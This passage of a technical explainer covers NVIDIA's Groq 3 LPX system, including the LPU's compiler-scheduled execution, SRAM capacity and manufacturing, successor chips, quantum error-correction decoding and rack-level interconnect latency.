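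The benefit of fixed timing should be clearest in the slowest responses. On 1 December, NVIDIA (2026) published tests of *decision models*, which return a single verdict instead of a text, such as whether an AI agent's next action is safe. On LPX, the 95th-percentile response time, which only the slowest 5 percent of decisions exceeded, was within 2 percent of the median. With Gemma 4 31B, the comparison hardware's median was 11 times as long as LPX's and its 95th percentile was 26 times as long, so its 95th percentile must have been about 2.4 times its median. The figures are from a summary that NVIDIA labels as AI-generated, and part of the spread in response times may come from requests waiting in a queue rather than from the chips.

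### How the compiler assigns cycles and addresses

Groq developed its compiler before the prototype hardware, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Groq Tensor Streaming Processor Delivers 1 PetaOPS of Compute*. The compiler needs the complete list of a model's operations, with the size and number format of every table involved. It also needs two delays for each instruction: how many cycles pass before the result appears on a stream, and how long after the instruction starts its input has to arrive. On most processors the instruction set leaves such timing out. Groq made it part of the instruction set, and Abts and colleagues give the time for one instruction as

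T = N + d + δ

where N is the number of tiles in the slice, d is the delay before the result appears, and δ is the distance in cycles to the place where the next slice needs it. With 20 tiles, and with example values of 5 for the delay and 10 for the distance, T is 35 cycles, or 23 nanoseconds at 1.5 GHz.

The compiler can use these times to track all 144 instruction queues cycle by cycle. If an instruction would start too early, the compiler inserts a NOP ("no operation") before it, and a single NOP can delay a queue for up to about 65,000 cycles. At the beginning of a program, all the queues wait at a Sync instruction until one of them issues a Notify, and they start together 35 cycles later. They need no further signals from one another until the program ends.

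The compiler also has to choose memory addresses so that no two operations use the same bank at once. Each memory slice has two banks, so it can read from one and write to the other in the same cycle. An operation that needs 16 streams of input gets its data from 16 different slices. Instructions are stored in SRAM too, and the compiler has to schedule their delivery, because an instruction queue that ran empty would fall out of sync with the others.

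The layout of data in memory affected how fast ResNet-50, the image-recognition network in the 2020 paper, could run. In the first version, each operation had to wait until the previous one had written out its whole result. Abts and colleagues spread the data over more slices and alternated between banks, so that the next operation could start reading earlier. This saved about 5,500 cycles, or 6 microseconds, and the program then took 49 microseconds per image. They could also predict the speed of two larger networks, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, because these repeat the same kinds of layer, whose durations were already known.

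The chip can correct single-bit memory errors without disrupting the schedule. Every 16 bytes carry nine check bits, and a slice that reads a stream corrects any single wrong bit. The chip can detect two wrong bits but not correct them, and may then have to interrupt the host computer.

NVIDIA uses the same approach in LPX. Its August post describes a compiler that also schedules the traffic between chips and overlaps it with computation. Because the schedule shows in advance when the chips will be busiest, the rack can prepare its power supply for those periods.

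### Where a fixed schedule fits badly

ServeTheHome reported from NVIDIA's Hot Chips talk that the LPU has no branching, so a program cannot jump to different instructions depending on a result. Much of a language model can run without branching, because an ordinary feed-forward network does the same multiplications for every token.

A mixture of experts is harder to schedule in advance because the gating network picks each token's experts while the model runs, so the compiler cannot know which weights a token will need. The first chip had one instruction that could help, Gather, which takes its addresses from a stream instead of from the program. The time of the read is then fixed even though the location isn't. Since each memory slice has its own addresses, the compiler would probably have to put a share of every expert in each slice involved.

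If the experts are on different chips, the number of tokens each chip receives also varies. In Mixtral 8×7B, an expert gets a quarter of the batch on average but could get all of it. A schedule that covers every case has to reserve enough time for each expert to process four times its average number of tokens. Reserving less would save time, but some tokens might not fit, and the system would need a rule for handling them.

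In its March post, NVIDIA assigns the experts to LPUs but doesn't explain how the routing fits the schedule. The Hot Chips talk included a slide on static scheduling of dynamic workloads, but ServeTheHome reported only that such scheduling is needed. NVIDIA presumably has a working method, since it markets LPX for mixture-of-experts models with trillions of weights. The amount of capacity the method wastes is unknown.

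Texts of different lengths pose a similar problem for attention, because its work grows with every token. A fixed program has to allow for the longest text it might receive, unless the operator keeps several versions compiled for different lengths. If the program always did the work for the longest text, that would explain why the Groq cards in Usami and colleagues' test were no faster with short texts.

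NVIDIA avoids most of this problem by leaving attention to the GPUs. The LPUs do the feed-forward work, which is the same for each token however long the text gets. But the GPUs do not run on the LPUs' fixed schedule, so data passes between them through an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. ServeTheHome describes it as a bridge between synchronous and asynchronous parts of the system. The problem remains when LPUs draft tokens for a larger model on the GPUs, because they then keep their own KV cache and their attention work grows with the text.

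New model architectures need compiler work before they run well, partly because their weight tables may not match the size of the chip's 320 × 320 arrays. ResNet-50 has many weight tables of 256 × 256, which fill only 64 percent of an array. Abts and colleagues trained a wider version that used the whole array, and its accuracy rose from 75.6 to 77.2 percent with no loss of speed. Large language models leave less of the array unused. Llama 3 70B, for example, represents each token as 8,192 numbers, which almost fill 26 blocks of 320. Newer forms of attention that select which earlier tokens to read are likely to be a bigger obstacle, because the selection depends on the text.

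Changing the batch size or how the model is divided among chips also requires recompiling. New weights for the same model should not, since the compiler needs only their sizes and positions. If the LP30 has as many instruction queues as the first chip, a rack has nearly 37,000, and the compiler must fill them all without conflicts. NVIDIA's March post gives no compile times. A wait of several hours would matter little to a company that runs one model for months, but would inconvenience one that often changes models or settings.

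NVIDIA has added LPUs to CUDA, its software platform for GPUs. ServeTheHome calls them "a fully-supported target for CUDA", but its report has only two sentences on the subject. This could mean that customers can write their own programs for the chip, or only that NVIDIA's existing tools can run ready-compiled models on it. Ordinary GPU kernels are unlikely to work unchanged, because they often contain branches and rely on the hardware to schedule them. Groq's 2020 paper includes short Python programs that assign data to individual streams, so programming the chip directly is at least possible.

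### Quantum error correction

The best public example of an LPU running something other than a neural network comes from quantum computing. NVIDIA announced it in a press release on 1 December 2026 and published a technical account the next day.

Quantum computers store information in *qubits*, which are prone to error. *TCBP-JOBS* (Howe, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) puts the failure rate at about one in a thousand operations, while useful programs need about one in ten billion. An *error-correcting code* brings the rate down to that level by spreading the information of one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones. The machine repeatedly measures a set of checks on the physical qubits. An ordinary computer program, the *decoder*, then uses the failed checks to work out which errors probably occurred.

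Superconducting quantum computers produce a new round of checks about every microsecond, and if the decoder is slower than that, unprocessed rounds pile up. Some operations also have to wait for the decoder's result, so one slow result delays everything that depends on it. Howe and colleagues therefore consider the slowest cases as important as the average. NVIDIA gives the required response time as around 10 microseconds, or about 15,000 cycles of the LPU's clock. On a GPU, launching a few kernels could use up most of that time.

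NVIDIA tested two kinds of code. The *surface code* needs connections only between neighboring qubits, but the number of physical qubits it needs grows with the square of the code's *distance*, a measure of how many errors it can handle. *Bivariate-bicycle codes* need far fewer physical qubits but more complicated connections. One of them, the *gross code*, stores 12 logical qubits in 144 physical ones, about a tenth of what surface codes of the same distance would need.

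Both decoders use *belief propagation*, which repeatedly passes estimates of how likely each error is between the checks and the possible errors. For the surface code, NVIDIA added a small neural network that turns the history of these estimates into better probabilities (trajectory-calibrated belief propagation, or TCBP). A method called union-find then grows clusters around the failed checks until it can correct each cluster separately. For the gross code, NVIDIA used a version of Relay-BP that handles the two types of qubit error together. Relay-BP runs belief propagation several times in a chain, with different settings for each run.

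| Code | Decoder on the LPU | Compared with | Reported gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | TCBP with union-find | PyMatching on a CPU | More than 10 times |
| Gross | Relay-BP, both error types together | Relay-BP on a GPU | More than 100 times |
| Gross | Relay-BP, both error types together | FPGA versions | 14 times per iteration |

NVIDIA also reports error rates comparable to or better than those of the leading decoders on CPUs, GPUs and FPGAs. As with the decision models, these results come from a summary that it labels as AI-generated.

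The 14-fold speedup over an FPGA applies to one iteration of belief propagation. The time to a finished answer also depends on the number of iterations and on moving data in and out of the chip, so LPX won't necessarily finish 14 times faster. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *英伟达发现Groq 3 LPX意外适合量子计算* (2026), describes the figure more broadly as a gain of nearly 14 times in performance, alongside an improvement of up to five times in accuracy.

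The large advantage over GPUs is more believable, because GPUs are poorly suited to such short tasks. Howe and colleagues, who also work at NVIDIA, needed 4.08 ms on a GPU to decode 12 rounds of the gross code with a different method. This is fast enough for quantum computers made of trapped ions or neutral atoms, whose rounds can take milliseconds, but about 340 times too slow for superconducting ones.

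Belief propagation is also a favorable case for the LPU. The error-correcting code alone determines which estimates go where, so the compiler can plan every exchange in advance, and each chip's SRAM has room for several batches of check results. Union-find is less suitable because its clusters grow wherever errors occur, so a fixed schedule has to allow for the worst case or stop at a set limit. The results are good evidence that an LPU can do regular work within microseconds, but weaker evidence about how it would run a mixture of experts, where the load on each chip changes from token to token.

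FPGAs remain strong competitors. *Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction* (2026) presents an FPGA decoder called Rapids, which keeps up with a surface code of distance 19. At a physical error rate of 0.15 percent, it left 240 times fewer logical errors than union-find, the only method previously run in real time at that distance. Union-find would need 1,921 physical qubits per logical qubit to match what Rapids achieves with 721, a saving of 62 percent. IT之家 reports a saving of more than 20 percent for LPX but does not give the baseline, so the two percentages cannot be used to rank the decoders. NVIDIA also argues that LPX is flexible because researchers can try a new decoding algorithm on it without adapting the hardware.

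## Why each chip holds only 500 megabytes, and how it is made

An LPU is fast only while its data stays in SRAM, and each LP30 has just 500 MB of it. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describe the LP30 as close to the largest die that a factory can print. It still holds so little because SRAM needs six transistors to store one bit, and an LPU also needs a lot of extra circuitry to read so much of its memory at once.

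### Six transistors for one bit

A DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor, and a single transistor connects the capacitor to the wire used to read and write the bit. The charge leaks away within a fraction of a second, and reading drains it, so the memory has to keep rewriting its contents. DRAM makers use a specialized process to form the capacitors, which makes it hard to put DRAM on the same die as a fast processor.

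An SRAM cell has six transistors and no capacitor. Four of the transistors form two inverters, circuits whose output is the opposite of their input. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, so the pair stays in one of two states while the power is on. The other two transistors connect the pair to the wires for reading and writing. The cell uses the same kind of transistor as the arithmetic circuits beside it. According to the publishing site HackerNoon, ordinary processors use SRAM only for small caches because each cell needs six transistors, compared with one in DRAM.

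Each chip's 500 MB is 4 billion bits. At six transistors per bit, storage alone takes 24 billion transistors, or nearly 26 billion if the LP30 adds nine check bits to every 16 bytes, as Groq's first chip did. In DRAM, which uses one transistor per bit, 24 billion transistors would store 3 GB, the capacity of one of the 96 memory dies in a Rubin GPU's HBM.

The area is harder to work out because the cell size depends on the manufacturer. TSMC's 5-nanometer process, N5, is a reasonable stand-in for the Samsung 4-nanometer process used for the LP30. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) gives the N5 cell as 0.021 square micrometers, so 4 billion cells would cover 84 mm². With an allowance for supporting circuits, the site's estimate of memory density works out at 33.3 million bits per mm², so 500 MB would take up 120 mm².

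Chip-printing machines can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², in one step. By this estimate, 500 MB would take up only 14 percent of the largest possible die. A die that size filled entirely with SRAM would hold about 3.6 GB, just over 1 percent of a Rubin GPU's 288 GB. So the size of an SRAM cell explains why an LPU can't come close to a GPU's capacity, but not why it has 500 MB instead of 1 or 2 GB.

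Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the bandwidth. Groq's first chip had 88 memory slices of 20 tiles, with two banks in each tile, for a total of 3,520 banks of about 65 kilobytes each. Many banks can deliver data in the same cycle, but each needs its own circuits for finding the right row and amplifying the signal, and these circuits add proportionally more area to a small bank than to a large one. The streams that carry data across the chip also need space between the banks. Patel and colleagues write that SRAM takes up a significant part of the LP30's area and the matrix multipliers very little, which suggests the memory occupies well over 120 mm².

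### The transistor count and die size

NVIDIA's technical post and product page give neither a die area nor a transistor count for the LP30. A comment in *Inside NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*, a forum thread on the chip-industry site SemiWiki, gives a total of 784 billion transistors for eight chips, or 98 billion each. The comment cites no source, so the number is unconfirmed.

Fitting 98 billion transistors on an 800 mm² die is physically possible, at a density of about 122 million per mm². NVIDIA's H100, a 2022 GPU made on a comparable TSMC process, has 80 billion on 814 mm², or 98 million per mm². Its successor, Blackwell, has 104 billion on each of two similarly large dies.

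Groq's first chip had 26.8 billion transistors on 725 mm², and about 11 billion of them stored data. If the LP30 has 98 billion, the number of transistors not used for storage grew from about 16 billion to 74 billion, although the number of multipliers seems to be the same. Faster links and support for FP8 would explain some of this nearly fivefold increase, but probably not all of it.

### Why a newer process adds little memory

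For decades, each new manufacturing process shrank SRAM and logic together. WikiChip Fuse uses a hypothetical chip of 10 billion transistors to show how this changed. Between TSMC's 16-nanometer and 5-nanometer processes, the chip's SRAM shrinks by a factor of 3.6. At 3 nanometers, the logic continues to shrink but the SRAM stays the same size, taking up nearly 30 percent of the chip, compared with less than 18 percent at 16 nanometers.

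The table applies published densities to 500 MB of memory. The figures for TSMC's 2-nanometer process, N2, come from Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, and the others come from WikiChip Fuse. N3B and N3E are two versions of TSMC's 3-nanometer process.

| Process | Cell size (µm²) | Million bits per mm² | Area of 500 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4 | – | 29 | 137 mm² |
| TSMC N5 | 0.021 | 33 | 120 mm² |
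| TSMC N3B | 0.0199 | 35 | 114 mm² |
| TSMC N3E | 0.021 | 33 | 120 mm² |
| TSMC N2 | 0.0175 | 40 | 100 mm² |

Moving the LP30 from a 5-nanometer-class process to N3E would therefore add no memory, and N2 would raise its capacity from 500 MB to only about 600 MB in the same space. *A 0.021 μm2 trigate SRAM Cell* had already demonstrated a 0.021 µm² cell in 2011, while exploring what a 10-nanometer process might achieve.

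One obstacle is random variation between transistors, which increases as they get smaller. The two inverters in a cell have to be closely matched. If they differ too much, reading the cell can flip its bit, or a write can fail. With 4 billion cells on a chip, even very rare failures matter. Designers had also packed the SRAM cell about as tightly as they could, so it gains little from the layout improvements that still shrink logic.

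The improvement at 2 nanometers comes with a new type of transistor, the nanosheet, whose width designers can adjust more finely. Design & Reuse's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) gives a density of 38.1 megabits per mm², nearly the same as Tom's Hardware, but a cell size of 0.021 µm² instead of 0.0175 µm². If both sizes are correct for their respective cells, some of the gain comes from smaller supporting circuits.

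The stall in SRAM scaling also makes SRAM more expensive on newer processes. According to SemiAnalysis, N3E costs about 35 percent more than the 5-nanometer generation. Logic circuits shrink enough to make up for this, but SRAM doesn't, so each bit costs about a third more. A chip that uses SRAM as its main memory therefore loses less by staying on a 4-nanometer process than a GPU would.

### From Groq's first chip to the LP30

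Groq chose to rely on SRAM when models were much smaller. xpu.pub's *What the Heck is a Groq?* points out that Groq started in 2016, a year before the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. BERT, a leading language model of the early 2020s, had 110 million parameters, which at one byte each would fill less than half of the first chip's SRAM. Some current models have 10,000 times as many parameters.

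GlobalFoundries manufactured the first chip on a 14-nanometer process, and the chip company Marvell did the physical design. Most competing AI chips already used TSMC's 7-nanometer process. Patel and colleagues consider the older process a sensible choice for a first product, since Groq mainly needed to prove that its architecture worked. The choice also allowed Groq to manufacture and package the chip entirely in the United States.

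Groq designed a second chip for Samsung's 4-nanometer process in Texas but never sold it. Patel and colleagues blame its SerDes, the circuits that convert data to and from a fast serial signal for the links between chips. The SerDes failed to reach the advertised 112 gigabits per second, and the design malfunctioned. This was a serious fault because an LPU can hardly work without its links to other chips.

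Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, called the LP30 a third-generation chip, but morethanmoore knew of only one earlier chip and suspected that a design in between had failed. Patel and colleagues describe such a chip and say that its link problems appear to be fixed in the LP30. They also report that NVIDIA had no part in designing the LP30.

The new chip has 2.2 times as much SRAM as the first, although WikiChip Fuse's example suggests that 3.6 times as much could fit in the same area. The example uses TSMC's processes, so the gain from GlobalFoundries' 14 nanometers to Samsung's 4 may have been smaller. Groq's designers may also have used some of the space for other things. Peak arithmetic speed rose by a factor of 1.6, from 750 trillion operations per second on one-byte whole numbers to 1.2 quadrillion in FP8. The increase in clock speed from 0.9 to 1.5 GHz can explain most of this.

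### Manufacturing without HBM or advanced packaging

Huang confirmed at the March conference that Samsung was already mass-producing the chip, according to Çelebi (2026) in *Samsung mass-producing Nvidia Groq 3 LPU on 4nm process*.

A GPU's HBM stacks connect to its processor through a layer with thousands of very fine wires, which requires specialized packaging such as TSMC's CoWoS. The LP30 is a single die with no memory stacks, so it doesn't need this packaging.

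NVIDIA can therefore make LPUs without using up parts it needs for GPUs. The International Energy Agency expects the HBM shortage, which began in 2025, to last until at least the end of 2027, according to an analysis that Patel and Singh cite. Patel and colleagues write that TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity was also limiting AI chip production in March, while Samsung's 4-nanometer process had no comparable shortage. They conclude that the LPU gives NVIDIA additional capacity that no competitor can get.

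Samsung's spare capacity seems to have shrunk since then. In *Samsung Foundry sees higher 4nm volumes as Nvidia ramps Groq 3*, Wang (2026) reported in August that Samsung's 4-nanometer lines were nearly full and prices were rising, though the share of working chips was improving. Wang gave an estimate of 10,000 wafers a month for Groq 3, rising above 15,000 in 2027.

A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 60 maximum-size dies, so 10,000 wafers would yield up to 600,000 chips. Neither company has published what share of the chips work. If half did, a month's wafers would supply nearly 1,200 LPX racks. Even if every chip worked, one rack would use more than four wafers of silicon to provide 128 GB of memory, less than half the HBM in a single Rubin GPU.

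NVIDIA also gives up a lot of arithmetic throughput. A Rubin GPU, which has two large dies made on a newer process, performs about 14 times as many FP8 operations per second as an LP30, or about seven times as many per die. xpu.pub notes that Groq's chips can serve large models on their own, but they need several racks to do work that a single GPU card can handle. NVIDIA avoids this by pairing LPX with GPUs, so the combined system still depends on HBM.

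NVIDIA had planned a different way to use less HBM. Rubin CPX, a GPU announced in September 2025, would have handled prefill using GDDR7, the cheaper memory used in graphics cards. It was missing from the roadmap in March 2026, and ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA* reports that company representatives, when asked about it, said they were concentrating on LPUs. LPX has therefore replaced CPX in NVIDIA's plans, although the two chips were meant for different stages of inference.

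### LP35 and LP40

NVIDIA has announced two successors but published few details about them. Most of the technical information comes from Patel and colleagues.

| Chip | Announced by NVIDIA | Reported by Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LP35 | 2027; NVFP4 number format | Samsung's 4-nanometer process; no other major changes expected |
| LP40 | 2028, with the Feynman GPU generation; NVLink connections | TSMC's N3P process; CoWoS-R packaging; stacked DRAM from SK Hynix |

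LP35 should fit more of a model into each chip by using the NVFP4 format, even if its SRAM doesn't grow. The smallest format LP30 supports is FP8, which uses one byte per weight. NVFP4 uses four bits per weight plus an eight-bit scaling factor for every 16 weights, an average of 4.5 bits. In that format, 500 MB would hold about 890 million weights instead of 500 million, a larger gain than any manufacturing process since 5 nanometers has given SRAM. The weights of a 31-billion-parameter model, which need about 62 LP30s according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), would fit on 35 chips. The chip would also read fewer bytes for each token. But the coarser format can make a model less accurate, so only models that tolerate it would get the full gain.

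LP40 would be a bigger change. N3P belongs to the same 3-nanometer family as N3E, so it offers hardly any more SRAM per mm² than a 5-nanometer process. Patel and colleagues say the plan is to bond DRAM directly onto the processor, joining the copper contacts of the two dies without solder. They expect this memory to be only slightly slower than SRAM and much faster than ordinary DRAM. This plan may explain why Longport's February summary mentioned three-dimensional stacking.

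Stacked DRAM would bring back the refresh pauses that Groq had avoided. The compiler could presumably schedule them itself, since they happen at regular intervals. The supply advantages would mostly disappear too. If the report is right, LP40 will compete with GPUs for TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers and advanced packaging, and will also need specialized DRAM.

The LP40's manufacturer may not be settled. A March report named TSMC, but Tech Times' *Samsung Pursues Nvidia HBM4E Supply and LP40 Foundry Work After Seoul Bilateral* (2026) reported in June that Samsung was negotiating to make the chip, after its chip chief, Jun Young-hyun, met Huang in Seoul. The June report describes negotiations, not an order. NVIDIA has confirmed that the chip will use NVLink, its own connection between GPUs, but ServeTheHome notes that NVLink could either link LPUs only to one another or connect them directly to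 GPUs.

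## How 256 LPUs are wired into one rack

Most current language models are too large for one LPU, so the chips in an LPX rack have to exchange results many times for each token. LPX connects its LPUs without the separate switch chips that carry such data in NVIDIA's GPU racks. Each LPU has direct links to 30 others in the rack and reaches the remaining 225 through one of those 30.

### The production rack

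The rack that NVIDIA ships contains 16 trays with 16 LPUs each. NVIDIA described it on 2 December 2026, in the technical post on quantum error correction. Each tray is two rack units (about 9 cm) high and holds the following parts.

| Part | Number per tray | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 LPU | 16, eight on each side of the board | Runs the model |
| FPGA with its own DRAM | 2 | Connects the LPUs to the CPU and to Ethernet |
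| Host CPU | 1 | Runs ordinary software and loads programs |
| BlueField-4 processor | 1 | Handles the tray's general network traffic |
| 400 Gb/s Ethernet link | 2 | Carries data to and from GPU racks |

Articles from the spring describe the layout that NVIDIA announced in March, with 32 trays of eight LPUs. Those trays were one unit high, so both versions take up 32 units of height, and the totals for the rack stayed the same. Patel and colleagues wrote that same month that they did not expect the 32-tray version to ship. They considered it very close to Groq's design from before the deal, and described a tray of 16 LPUs instead. Before the launch, the anonymous investor NLST had also given the layout as 16 trays of 16, which matches the product but looked like a mistake in March.

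Some later articles mix the two versions. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production*, from August, gives 16 LPUs per tray in the text and eight in a caption. It also lists 32 optical links per tray, which would be right for eight LPUs with four links each, but NVIDIA's December figure is 64.

### The links of one LPU

Data leaves an LPU on *lanes*, each made of two pairs of wires, one for sending and one for receiving. The LP30 has 96 lanes, and NVIDIA counts each as a C2C link. Patel and colleagues account for 95 of them.

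| Destination | Chips | Lanes to each | Lanes in total | Useful data each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPUs in the same tray | 15 | 4 | 60 | 750 GB/s |
| LPUs in other trays, one per tray | 15 | 2 | 30 | 375 GB/s |
| LPUs in other racks | – | – | 4 | 50 GB/s |
| FPGA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12.5 GB/s |
| Total | | | 95 | 1,188 GB/s |

Neither NVIDIA nor Patel and colleagues explain the 96th lane. Groq's first chip grouped its lanes in fours. If this chip does too, it could not have exactly 95 lanes, so the 96th may be left over.

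The table assumes 100 Gb/s of useful data per lane in each direction. NVIDIA uses the raw rate of 112 Gb/s, or 14 GB/s, for its rack total of 640 TB/s. Patel and colleagues reproduce that total by counting only the 90 lanes that run to other LPUs in the same rack:

256 LPUs × 90 lanes × 14 GB/s × 2 directions = 645 TB/s

NVIDIA rounds the bandwidth of one LPU to 2.5 TB/s, and 256 times 2.5 is 640. Using all 96 lanes would give 688 TB/s.

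The 640 TB/s figure counts every byte twice, once when one LPU sends it and once when another receives it. With every link in the rack busy in both directions, the LPUs could exchange at most 288 TB of useful data per second. They can read their SRAM about 133 times as fast, so it makes sense for the compiler to leave the weights in place and move only the much smaller lists of numbers that represent tokens.

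Any LPU can reach any other in the rack in at most two hops. To reach a chip in another tray, an LPU can send data through its own partner in that tray or through the target's partner in its own tray. The compiler can therefore choose between two equally short routes to each of the 225 chips that an LPU has no direct link to.

The same 90 lanes would also fit the March layout, which had eight LPUs per tray. Each chip would have had four lanes to each of its seven neighbors and two lanes to each of 31 partners in other trays, for a total of 90. NVIDIA has not published how it allocated the lanes in that version. If it used this pattern, the larger tray cuts the wiring between trays from 15,872 pairs to 7,680 by moving many of the connections onto the circuit boards.

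### Wires within a tray, between trays and between racks

Within a tray, all connections between LPUs run through the circuit board. The 16 chips form 120 pairs, and at four lanes per pair the board needs 480 lanes, or 960 pairs of wires. Mounting eight LPUs on the underside, directly below the eight on top, shortens these paths. This wiring density is one reason the boards are expensive.

Signals travel between trays over a copper backplane at the rear of the rack. Each tray plugs into it through connectors, so technicians don't have to attach thousands of separate cables. Patel and colleagues calculate the number of wire pairs in the backplane from the 480 lanes between one tray's LPUs and other trays, plus another 30 from the tray's two FPGAs. That makes 510 lanes, or 1,020 pairs, per tray. Since each pair connects two trays, the backplane for all 16 trays has 16 × 1,020 ÷ 2 = 8,160 pairs.

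Each LPU's four remaining lanes, 64 per tray in total, run to the front of the tray and on to other racks. Patel and colleagues expect eight sockets per tray, each carrying one lane from each of eight LPUs. They expect the racks to form a chain, with each tray connected to the tray in the same position in two other racks. They describe groups of four racks, or 1,024 LPUs, which is consistent with Tom's Hardware's Hot Chips report that the design scales past 1,000. NVIDIA calls these links optical, but Patel and colleagues think copper cables with built-in amplifiers could cover the distance.

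An LPU can send 50 GB/s to other racks, compared with 1,125 GB/s within its own rack. Operations that require LPUs to exchange data frequently therefore belong inside one rack. Passing a token from the last layer in one rack to the first layer in the next takes much less bandwidth.

### What the FPGAs do

An LPU has no circuits for Ethernet or for PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its accessories. It can reach them only through a single lane to one of the tray's FPGAs, each of which serves eight LPUs. The FPGA translates between Groq's C2C format and Ethernet or PCIe. Data to and from the GPUs also passes through the FPGAs.

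Each FPGA also has a link to an FPGA in each of the other trays, at 25 or 50 Gb/s. Patel and colleagues believe these links help coordinate the LPUs, but NVIDIA has not confirmed this.

The FPGAs also supply most of the rack's DRAM. NVIDIA's March tray had up to 256 GB attached to its FPGA logic and 128 GB attached to the host CPU, which comes to 12.3 TB for 32 trays. Since NVIDIA's product page lists 12 TB for the rack, the production tray probably has twice the March tray's memory. According to Patel and colleagues, an operator can keep KV caches in this DRAM when LPUs handle all of decode.

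Loading weights from this memory is very slow because only a single lane runs to each LPU. Refilling an LPU's SRAM takes 40 milliseconds, about 140 times as long as the rack took per token in NVIDIA's August benchmark.

In *GTC 2026 recap*, Lockwood (2026) sketched a similar scheme for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 256 experts per layer. Each LPU would handle one expert and fetch its weights for the next layer from DRAM while computing the current one. One expert has 44 MB of weights per layer, which take 3.5 milliseconds to fetch at 12.5 GB/s. The model's 58 mixture-of-experts layers would therefore take 0.2 seconds per token, or about five tokens per second, which is much too slow for a machine built for speed. A model of this size needs several racks so that all its experts can stay in SRAM.

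### Why splitting a small operation usually gains little

*Tensor parallelism* splits one multiplication by a table of weights across several chips. If each chip holds some of the table's columns, it computes some of the results completely, and the chips then exchange these results. If each chip holds some of the rows, it computes a partial sum for every result, and the chips then add these sums together. Either way, each chip reads only part of the weights but must wait for the exchange to finish before it can continue with the complete result.

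The time for one transfer is

transfer time = fixed delay + amount of data ÷ link bandwidth

In its August post, NVIDIA calls the fixed delay *first-bit latency*. On an ordinary network, it includes the time needed to choose a link, get the sender and receiver ready, and resolve conflicts when two chips try to use the same link.

The amount of data in each exchange depends on the batch size. With hundreds of requests in a batch, each exchange carries results for hundreds of tokens, and the fixed delay hardly matters. A single request sends little data but has the same delay. Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* points out that faster links help very little in that case.

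If a model has 31 billion one-byte weights divided equally among 60 layers, a Rubin GPU needs 27 microseconds to read the weights of one layer. Eight GPUs sharing the layer need 3.4 microseconds, but they must also exchange data. If they do so twice per layer, after attention and after the feed-forward network, and each exchange has a fixed delay of 5 microseconds, the layer takes 13.4 microseconds. Eight GPUs are then only twice as fast as one. With 72 GPUs, the layer takes 10.4 microseconds, 10 of which are delay. The actual delay depends on the hardware and software.

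Tom's Hardware reported a chip-to-chip latency of 350 nanoseconds for LPX, or about 525 cycles of the LPU's clock. A single 320-byte vector takes another 6.4 nanoseconds to cross the four lanes between two LPUs in a tray, for a total of about 356. Doubling the bandwidth would save only about 3 of those 356 nanoseconds. Transfer time equals the latency only when the message reaches about 17.5 kilobytes.

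The next table applies this latency to the same model, again with two exchanges per layer. It assumes one hop per exchange within a tray and two across the whole rack.

| LPUs sharing each layer | Reading weights | Waiting for links | One layer | All 60 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.72 µs | 0.70 µs | 2.42 µs | 145 µs |
| 16 (one tray) | 0.22 µs | 0.70 µs | 0.92 µs | 55 µs |
| 256 (the rack) | 0.01 µs | 1.40 µs | 1.41 µs | 85 µs |

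The model runs 2.6 times as fast on a whole tray as on two chips. Spreading it across the whole rack makes it slower than on one tray, because almost no reading time is left to save and every exchange between chips takes an extra hop.

The best choice may differ in practice. These reading times assume the full SRAM bandwidth of 150 TB/s. If only about 31 TB/s can reach the multipliers, as the streams on Groq's first chip suggest, splitting layers across the whole rack is faster, at 88 microseconds compared with 105 for splitting them within a tray. Long texts also favor using more chips, because their KV caches add to the data to be read. The calculation leaves out transfer time and the handover from one tray to the next.

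The measured time of 290 microseconds per token is well above all these figures. With 120 exchanges per token, link latency would add up to 42 microseconds if every exchange stayed within a tray, or 84 if every exchange crossed the rack. Link latency is therefore probably a noticeable share of the measured time, but not most of it, unless the real program needs many more exchanges.

### Sending data without asking first

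*A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning* (Abts, Kimmell and colleagues, 2022) describes how Groq removed much of the fixed delay in systems built from its first chip. On an ordinary network, a processor that needs data sends a request to another processor, which looks up the data and replies. In Groq's system, the compiler has already determined when the data will be ready and which chip needs it, so the sending chip transmits it in the right cycle without waiting for a request.

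GPUs that exchange data through shared memory also have to wait for a flag. The sender sets the flag after writing the data and confirming that the write is complete, and the receiver checks it before using the data. An LPU needs no flag because its program reads the data only after its scheduled arrival.

The compiler also prevents conflicts on the links. Suppose chips A and B both need to send data to chip D, and A can reach D through either B or C. On an ordinary network, A might send its data through B, run into a queue on the link from B to D, and switch to C only after detecting the delay. Groq's compiler has the complete list of transfers in advance, so it sends A's data through C from the start. The network hardware has no queues beyond very small buffers at the ends of the links. Vectors don't need destination addresses because their routes are already part of the program, so there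 are only eight bytes of overhead for each 320-byte vector.

When data has to take two hops, the LPU in the middle acts as a router. It receives each vector, holds it briefly in SRAM and forwards it without waiting for the rest of the data. ServeTheHome's report from Hot Chips confirms that LPX still works this way, with every chip acting as both processor and router.

Forwarding can also speed up large transfers. An LPU has only 50 GB/s of bandwidth to any one neighbor in its tray, but it can send part of the data directly and the rest through the other 14 LPUs. In the eight-chip systems in the 2022 paper, this helped only with transfers above about 8 kilobytes. LPX has faster links, so its threshold should be near 17.5 kilobytes, the size at which transfer time equals the latency of an extra hop.

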